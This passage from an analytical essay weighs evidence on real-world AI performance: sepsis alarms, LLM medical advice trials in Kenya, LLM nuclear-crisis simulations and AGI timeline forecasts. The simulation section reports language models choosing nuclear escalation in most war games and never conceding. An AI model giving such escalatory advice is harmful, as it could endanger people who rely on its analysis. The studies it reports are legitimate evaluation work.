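The Epic Sepsis Model is a simpler system that hospitals used much more widely. It comes with patient-record software from the company Epic and warns staff that someone may be developing sepsis, but it doesn't recommend doses. Its first version was a formula that added up a patient's measurements with fixed weights.

Researchers usually measure how well such a model separates patients by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In the best-known test, by Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan in 2021, the model missed two thirds of the patients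 with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement, but performance still varied a lot between institutions and most alarms were false.

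A model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have it, and that an alarm detects 80% of them but also goes off for 10% of the others. It will go off for 40 patients with sepsis and 95 without it. Staff who get more than two false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all.

The first version's uneven results resemble those of a robot that works in one kitchen and fails in the next. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and habits, even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Training on local records helped, as local training does with robots. The second version may also be vulnerable to the brake-light problem, because its inputs include the medicines a patient has received. An alarm could go off because a doctor already suspects sepsis and has started treatment.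 It would count as a correct prediction but come too late to help. The burden of false alarms depends partly on workflow, since a hospital can decide who gets an alarm and how urgent it must be.

### Language models that advise patients and doctors

A language model learns medicine from an enormous amount of text, not from one hospital's dosing decisions. It does very well when somebody else has gathered the facts. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised study in which 92 clinicians worked on five complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources made better decisions than those who couldn't. But the written cases already contained the relevant facts, much as OpenAI Five received the current game state from Dota.

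Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the facts. They gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked which condition might be responsible and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever source they liked.

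| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used the models did no better than the control group. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations. Users often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

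Most of this failure comes from the exchange between person and model. The models could usually name the condition when given the whole scenario, but somebody with a headache doesn't know which other symptoms matter, so a good adviser has to ask. A robot similarly has to look under the napkin for the rest of the cutlery. The models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients had predicted how badly real users would do, and that lesson for testing is more likely to last.

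Clinicians in Kenya benefited more from the same model, GPT-4o. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most staff there are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. AI Consult checks their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before they continue, but they make the decision themselves.

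The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. At that rate, the tool prevents one diagnostic error about every 18 visits. During the study, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, so the clinicians seem to have learned from the tool.

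Getting clinicians to use the advice took a lot of work. In an earlier version they had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and didn't want to take it back. The final version runs whenever a clinician finishes filling in an important part of the record. Its effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use it.

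The results are weakened by the fact that Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study themselves. The reviewers also judged care from written notes, so a tool that improves the notes could appear to improve the care. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this up with a randomised trial at Penda, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days.

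Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 prevented to one caused. Notes were clearly better when clinicians had the tool, and experts were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, less than the average saving on antibiotics.

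Better decisions may have made little difference because only about 2% of treatments failed. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths. Another likely reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

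The Penda results therefore suggest that workflow and users mattered more than any of the three difficulties. GPT-4o gave mostly good advice without further training for Kenyan clinics, because the developers could put local guidelines and a few examples into its instructions. When red warnings about missing medical history came up too often, Penda changed the tool's goals the same way, by rewording the instructions to make it more lenient. That took far less work than teaching Physical Intelligence's robot to centre a shirt collar, though it's possible only if someone can put the new standard into words.

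### Simulated nuclear crises

Military advice is much harder to test than medical advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. But language models could still influence the analysis that leaders read, so researchers have tested the models in imaginary crises.

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

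At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Deadlines therefore seem to matter a great deal, but Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

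Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found very different results when they asked models single questions. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied details such as which country the model was advising. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time.

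Some of the contrast arises because each game gave the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so if each of the two players had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, at least one would do so in nearly half of the games. The rest of the contrast must come from differences in the models and the set-up. Payne's players had an opponent, territory to gain and a way to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation in a situation without a winner. Neither figure measures how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

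Simulations are better at showing that a model is unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked models each crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, the models gave the same answer every time for just 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Consistency isn't enough to make a model safe to rely on either, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

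Changing the country had a large effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may not be a failure to generalise, because countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser should take them into account. When they advised China, for example, a quarter of the answers in one sample mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues had neither correct answers nor human experts' answers to compare with the models' answers. Earlier researchers did compare models with national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

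A fixed list of options can also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added. On arms control, the models picked it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing to cooperate under certain conditions. Real negotiators do this constantly, but the original list allowed only cooperation or refusal.

Of the three difficulties, these simulations mostly involve planning for a disputed goal. Payne's game had a winner, but GPT-5.2 often seemed to prioritise avoiding escalation over winning, and a real government might prefer that. Whether it was bad play or good judgement depends on values that the game doesn't settle. The simulations also leave out the human leader, who might ignore the advice, as Penda's clinicians often did, or trust it too much.

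Researchers can check simulated results on a real robot, and a hospital can eventually run a trial, but crisis simulations can't be tested this way. Payne hopes to make them more useful by calibrating them against how people are known to reason. But no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use in some 80 years, so there is no record of the most important decisions to compare the simulations with.

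## What the gap implies for forecasts of imminent AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost anything a person can do. Forecasters disagree about whether that includes physical work, so how much a robot's failures matter to a forecast can depend heavily on the definition used.

### Definitions with and without a robot

On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,800 people have estimated when the first general AI system will appear. In March 2026 their estimate was September 2032, according to a copy of the question saved by the Longterm Wiki. The wiki lists some of the requirements. The system must pass a very hard Turing test, convincing judges in conversation that it is human. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many fields, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average. It also needs general robotic abilities, such as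 assembling a detailed model kit of a Ferrari racing car.

The model car is a demanding test, because Rivière and Denain gave assembling IKEA furniture their lowest rating and the parts of a model car are much smaller. But a company could train its robot on one kit thousands of times, so a robot that passed might still be unable to clear a family's table.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) leaves physical work out of its definition of AGI. To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

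The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

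Surprisingly, the definition without robots produced a date almost 18 years later than the one with them. This is partly because different people answered, but the institute's standard for desk work is also far stricter. A system that passes exams and builds model cars could still be worse than a good lawyer or chief executive. So a milestone isn't necessarily close just because it leaves out robots.

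A fairer comparison would put two questions to the same forecasters, and Metaculus comes close to this. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks about a weaker system that doesn't need robotic abilities. In October 2025 the site's estimates were October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the full one. The robotics requirement probably accounts for some of those five and a half years, but the full question is harder in other ways too.

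It can be unclear whether company leaders' predictions cover physical work. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting AI to surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" in perhaps two or three years. The evidence from robots counts heavily against this prediction if "almost everything" includes physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, but much less if it means only work at a computer.

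### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil expects AGI to take decades, but for reasons other than robots' inability to clear a table. His median estimate is about 20 years until AI can do all *remote work*, meaning jobs that people can do from home, and he gives it a 30% chance of happening within ten years. Because these estimates concern remote work, they could stay almost unchanged even if a home robot failed every test.

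Erdil bases his main argument on revenue growth. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and, he estimates, around $20 trillion worldwide. AI that did all this work might earn about that much. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But such fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more since. Erdil expects the growth rate of AI revenue to fall by around 30% with each doubling.

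That assumption makes an enormous difference. OpenAI and Anthropic together had an annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Going from there to $20 trillion takes about 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is less than eight years. If the growth rate falls by 30% each time, every doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before:

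$$1 + 1.43 + 1.43^2 + \dots \approx 33\ \text{years}$$

If the first doubling took six months instead of a year, the total would be about 17 years. Erdil's slowdown doesn't seem to have started yet. In April 2025 he put the whole AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, and 15 months later two companies were earning $100 billion.

Erdil also argues from computing power. He estimates that a human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. By that measure, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 together had the computing power of about four million brains. If prices keep falling at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, then in 20 years it will have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

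AI wouldn't need so much computing power if it used that power much more efficiently than people do. Erdil doubts that it will at first, based on Moravec's paradox. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like online research. He expects this advantage to shrink further as AI takes on tasks that human brains do well.

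GPT-6 Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games fit this pattern. It used fewer moves than most people, but at its highest setting the computing cost per game was about 24 times the volunteers' basic pay. At those prices it would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's cost requirement. Prices may fall quickly, though, and a few games are a poor guide to the cost of office work.

Robots add little to either argument. They illustrate Moravec's paradox, but Erdil's date depends on how fast revenue and computing power grow and on whether AI can speed up its own development.

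### Mathematics and programming as the new games

AlphaGo Zero could practise Go millions of times because a computer could score every game. AI systems can practise mathematics and programming in a similar way, because a proof checker can check a formal proof and tests can check a program without waiting for a person's judgement. A sceptic can therefore argue that recent successes in these fields, like the earlier victories at Go, reveal little about how well AI would do at management, law or scientific research.

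However, the results in mathematics are much more impressive than winning a game. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

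Todd had expected new insights to be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. But AI has now solved problems that nobody had solved before, which it couldn't have done if it could only reuse answers from its training data. The proofs show that a system can go far beyond human achievements when its work is easy to check. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

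METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has some of the best evidence on how far the recent progress extends. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the models' scores on an index Anthropic uses to track their capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

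METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of this acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders can't easily judge which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

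The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so how well that evidence applies to more complicated work is uncertain.

### What happens when the task is messy

METR also measures *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

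The update included tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on them. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the judgement tasks and wasn't surprised by the results, but said that a fuller picture would take much more work.

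Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is more relevant to AGI than a failure to fold towels. Earlier models showed a similar weakness in programming. METR had rated its original tasks by how closely they matched the messiness of real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's.

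A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI's ability at messy work also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is widening, because from June to October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and the tasks employees give AI may not be typical of their work. But if the gap keeps widening, AGI forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks will be much too early, even for desk work.

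The table compares tasks by whether they involve physical work and whether someone can check the result quickly and exactly.

| | Quick, exact check | No quick, exact check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No physical work | Go and mathematical proofs: AI has surpassed the best people | Designing AI evaluations: AI produced nothing useful |
| Physical work | Drone racing: AI has beaten human champions | Clearing a family's table: robots often fail |

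AI has done well in the left-hand column and badly in the right-hand column, with or without a robot. There are too few examples to prove a rule, and robots have extra problems, such as too little practice. But the examples suggest that some of what holds back household robots also holds back AI systems that do research or give advice. If so, robot failures are slightly better evidence about non-physical AGI than they would be if robots struggled only with touch and movement.

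Besides using exact checks, developers can train reward models on people's preferences, and Silver and Sutton want to learn rewards from measurable signals in the world. Progress on tasks like METR's evaluation design would show whether these methods work well enough.

### Would automated research solve robotics?

Some forecasters accept that robots are behind but don't think it matters much. On this software-first view, once AI is good at programming and research, it can work out how to build better robots. The best-known version is AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (ability far beyond that of humans) during 2027.

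Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later update raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Not counting any help from AI, they expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

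METR's estimate supports the first part of this view, because AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. It also counts against Erdil, who wrote in 2025 that he didn't expect substantial acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

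Still, doubling the pace would be much slower than the runaway progress in AI 2027. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months while the supply of computing power no more than doubles. He thinks research will run short of computing power for experiments and of real-world data, however many AI researchers there are. He also thinks researchers' jobs are about as hard to automate as other remote work because they contain many messy details. The models' failure to design a useful evaluation fits this claim.

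Suppose AI does automate most research. How much this speeds up robotics depends on how much of the work is physical, such as building hands, recording demonstrations and waiting for trials to finish. If physical work takes a share $d$ of the time and AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, robotics as a whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{d + (1-d)/k}$$

If physical work takes half of the time, making the rest ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster. If physical work takes a tenth of the time, the whole process becomes 5.3 times faster.

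Research can also reduce $d$. Pretraining has already cut the data that Generalist's robots need for a new task, and better simulators could replace more of the physical practice. Erdil's own explanation of Moravec's paradox supports the software-first case. If people handle objects well mainly because their brains have a better learning method, human or AI researchers might discover such a method without building millions of robots.

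Other parts of the work are harder to speed up. If Brooks is right that dexterity needs a good sense of touch, somebody has to design and manufacture the sensors. Companies also have to prove that their robots are reliable, which takes many trials. Thinking faster doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, though using more robots gets through them sooner.

The software-first view is therefore a good reason not to infer from today's robots that non-physical AGI is far off. If AGI is defined to include physical work, the view implies a delay after the research breakthrough, and nobody has good evidence about how long that delay would be.

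### Sudden breakthroughs and slow deployment

Narayanan thinks forecasting breakthroughs is mostly futile. Robotics could advance as suddenly as computer vision did, and today's robots would then be a poor guide to those of 2035. But he argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that society would have time to adapt, because even breakthrough technologies spread slowly. Electric power, for example, took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

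Growth rates suggest that Brooks is right about robots. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the total number of SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very fast for any complex technology. At that rate, a company with 10,000 household robots in use would take about 21 years to reach 10 million. It could take less time, because a robot is much easier to build than a rocket, but a factory still has to make each one.

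AI software can spread much faster because it runs in data centres and reaches customers over the internet. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows how quickly people have started paying for it. Even so, Todd found no large effects on employment or GDP so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Reorganising a company around a model can take years, even though buying access takes minutes.

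Whether slow deployment delays AGI depends on the definition. Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce a general AI system, so a single working robot in a laboratory could be enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires the system to be commercially available at a limited cost, but not widely used. Slow deployment therefore matters far more to a forecast of AGI's effects on jobs than to a forecast of when either definition will be met.

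Narayanan is also sceptical about desk work. He thinks AI's medical reasoning, for example, is limited by how much anyone knows about medicine, and that better reasoning can't quickly overcome this limit. He admits he could be wrong about reasoning, just as others could be wrong about robots. The mathematical proofs don't settle this, because mathematicians can make progress without new measurements of the world.

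### How past forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of what AI can do on a computer have mostly been too cautious. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months.

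The table lists some forecasts that Todd and others have checked. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
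| AI 2027 | $38 billion annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The institute's panel was still answering its survey when METR published the 3.1-hour result. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she predicted that the time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated the latest model's horizon at about 12 hours, up from five. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative, although the new estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

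Todd attributes his errors partly to picking numbers between the old trend and the faster one that began after 2024, because he wasn't sure the faster progress would last. Forecasters who underestimated progress on programming and mathematics benchmarks may also have made the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI too late, even though its definition of AGI includes messy work that those benchmarks leave out. Moving the medians a few years earlier would be reasonable, but we can't tell from the forecasters' benchmark errors how far to move them.

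Predictions about robots and self-driving cars have often erred in the opposite direction. In January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, mostly that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He reviewed them in the summer of 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and declared several correct ahead of time.

| Technology | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in summer 2026 |
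| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | correct: Waymo planned to reach ten major cities in 2026 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | correct: nobody has reliably shown even one |
| Robots in use that carry parcels from a vehicle into a house | 2028 | correct: nobody has given a plausible demonstration |
| Generally available dexterous robot hands | 2030 | still open |
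| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 | still open, and possibly too optimistic |

Brooks deserves credit for committing to dates that many people thought pessimistic at the time, though he now considers some of them too optimistic. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, so his prediction about driverless taxis will still count as correct if they don't reach 50 cities until 2060. His record is therefore good evidence that the enthusiasts of 2018 were wrong about robots, but weaker evidence that he can predict when robots will succeed.

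He also grades his own predictions, and some verdicts depend on definitions. He argues that Waymo hasn't delivered fully driverless cars because remote staff can guide them, though he relaxed this standard for his prediction about 50 cities. He also complained that humanoids perform only in homes that are really film sets. A few weeks later, Figure tested its robot in 30 rented homes, which makes his complaint less convincing even if they looked like show homes, as one reporter thought. But the test didn't demonstrate the robot he described, which could cope with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of almost any home.

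Brooks predicted that AI's next big idea would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but he admits he didn't foresee that it would be language models. His newest forecast is that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He could be surprised again if general language models turn out to control robots well, as some recent experiments suggest.

These records don't justify adjusting all AI forecasts in the same way. Todd's evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics is a poor reason to expect household robots sooner, as is Brooks's success in forecasting self-driving cars for expecting slow progress in programming. A forecast of AGI that includes physical work has to combine predictions about tasks like mathematics and programming with predictions about physical tasks.

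### One robot result, two forecasts

An example with invented probabilities shows how much a forecast can depend on whether the definition of AGI requires physical work. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will outperform professionals at all non-physical work by 2035. If it does, she thinks there is a 50% chance that robots will also be able to do ordinary physical work by then. Her forecast for AGI by 2035 is then 40% if the definition doesn't require physical work and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% if it does.

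Now suppose that by the end of 2027 a company has trained its robot on several times as much data, but the robot still fails nearly half of its chores in unfamiliar homes. The forecaster thinks this result had a 30% chance if robots will be capable by 2035, and a 60% chance if they won't. She multiplies the probability of each future by the chance of the result in that future.

| Situation in 2035 | Probability before the result | Chance of the result | Product |
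| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does all non-physical work, robots are capable | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| AI does all non-physical work, robots are not capable | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| AI can't do all non-physical work, robots are capable | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.018 |
| AI can't do all non-physical work, robots are not capable | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.324 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.522 |

Dividing by the total gives her new forecasts:

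$$P(\text{AGI without physical work}) = \frac{0.060 + 0.120}{0.522} \approx 34\%, \qquad P(\text{AGI with physical work}) = \frac{0.060}{0.522} \approx 11\%$$

The same robot result nearly halves the forecast that includes physical work, from 20% to 11%, but lowers the other only from 40% to 34%. If the robot had done well, the first forecast would have risen to 29% and the second to 46%.

Her forecast without physical work changes only because she thinks progress in robotics and progress in desk work are connected. If she thought capable robots were equally likely whether or not AI had mastered desk work, the robot's performance on chores would not be evidence about desk work, and that forecast would stay at 40%.

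Someone with the software-first view could start from the same forecasts and lower them less. If robots improve only after AI has automated most research, they will probably still be failing in 2027 even if they are capable by 2035. Suppose this forecaster gives the disappointing result a 55% chance if robots will be capable by 2035, and 60% if they won't. The forecasts then fall only to 39% without physical work and 19% with it. Much of the argument about what robots imply for AGI is therefore about whether robotics will advance steadily from here or only after AI has automated most research.
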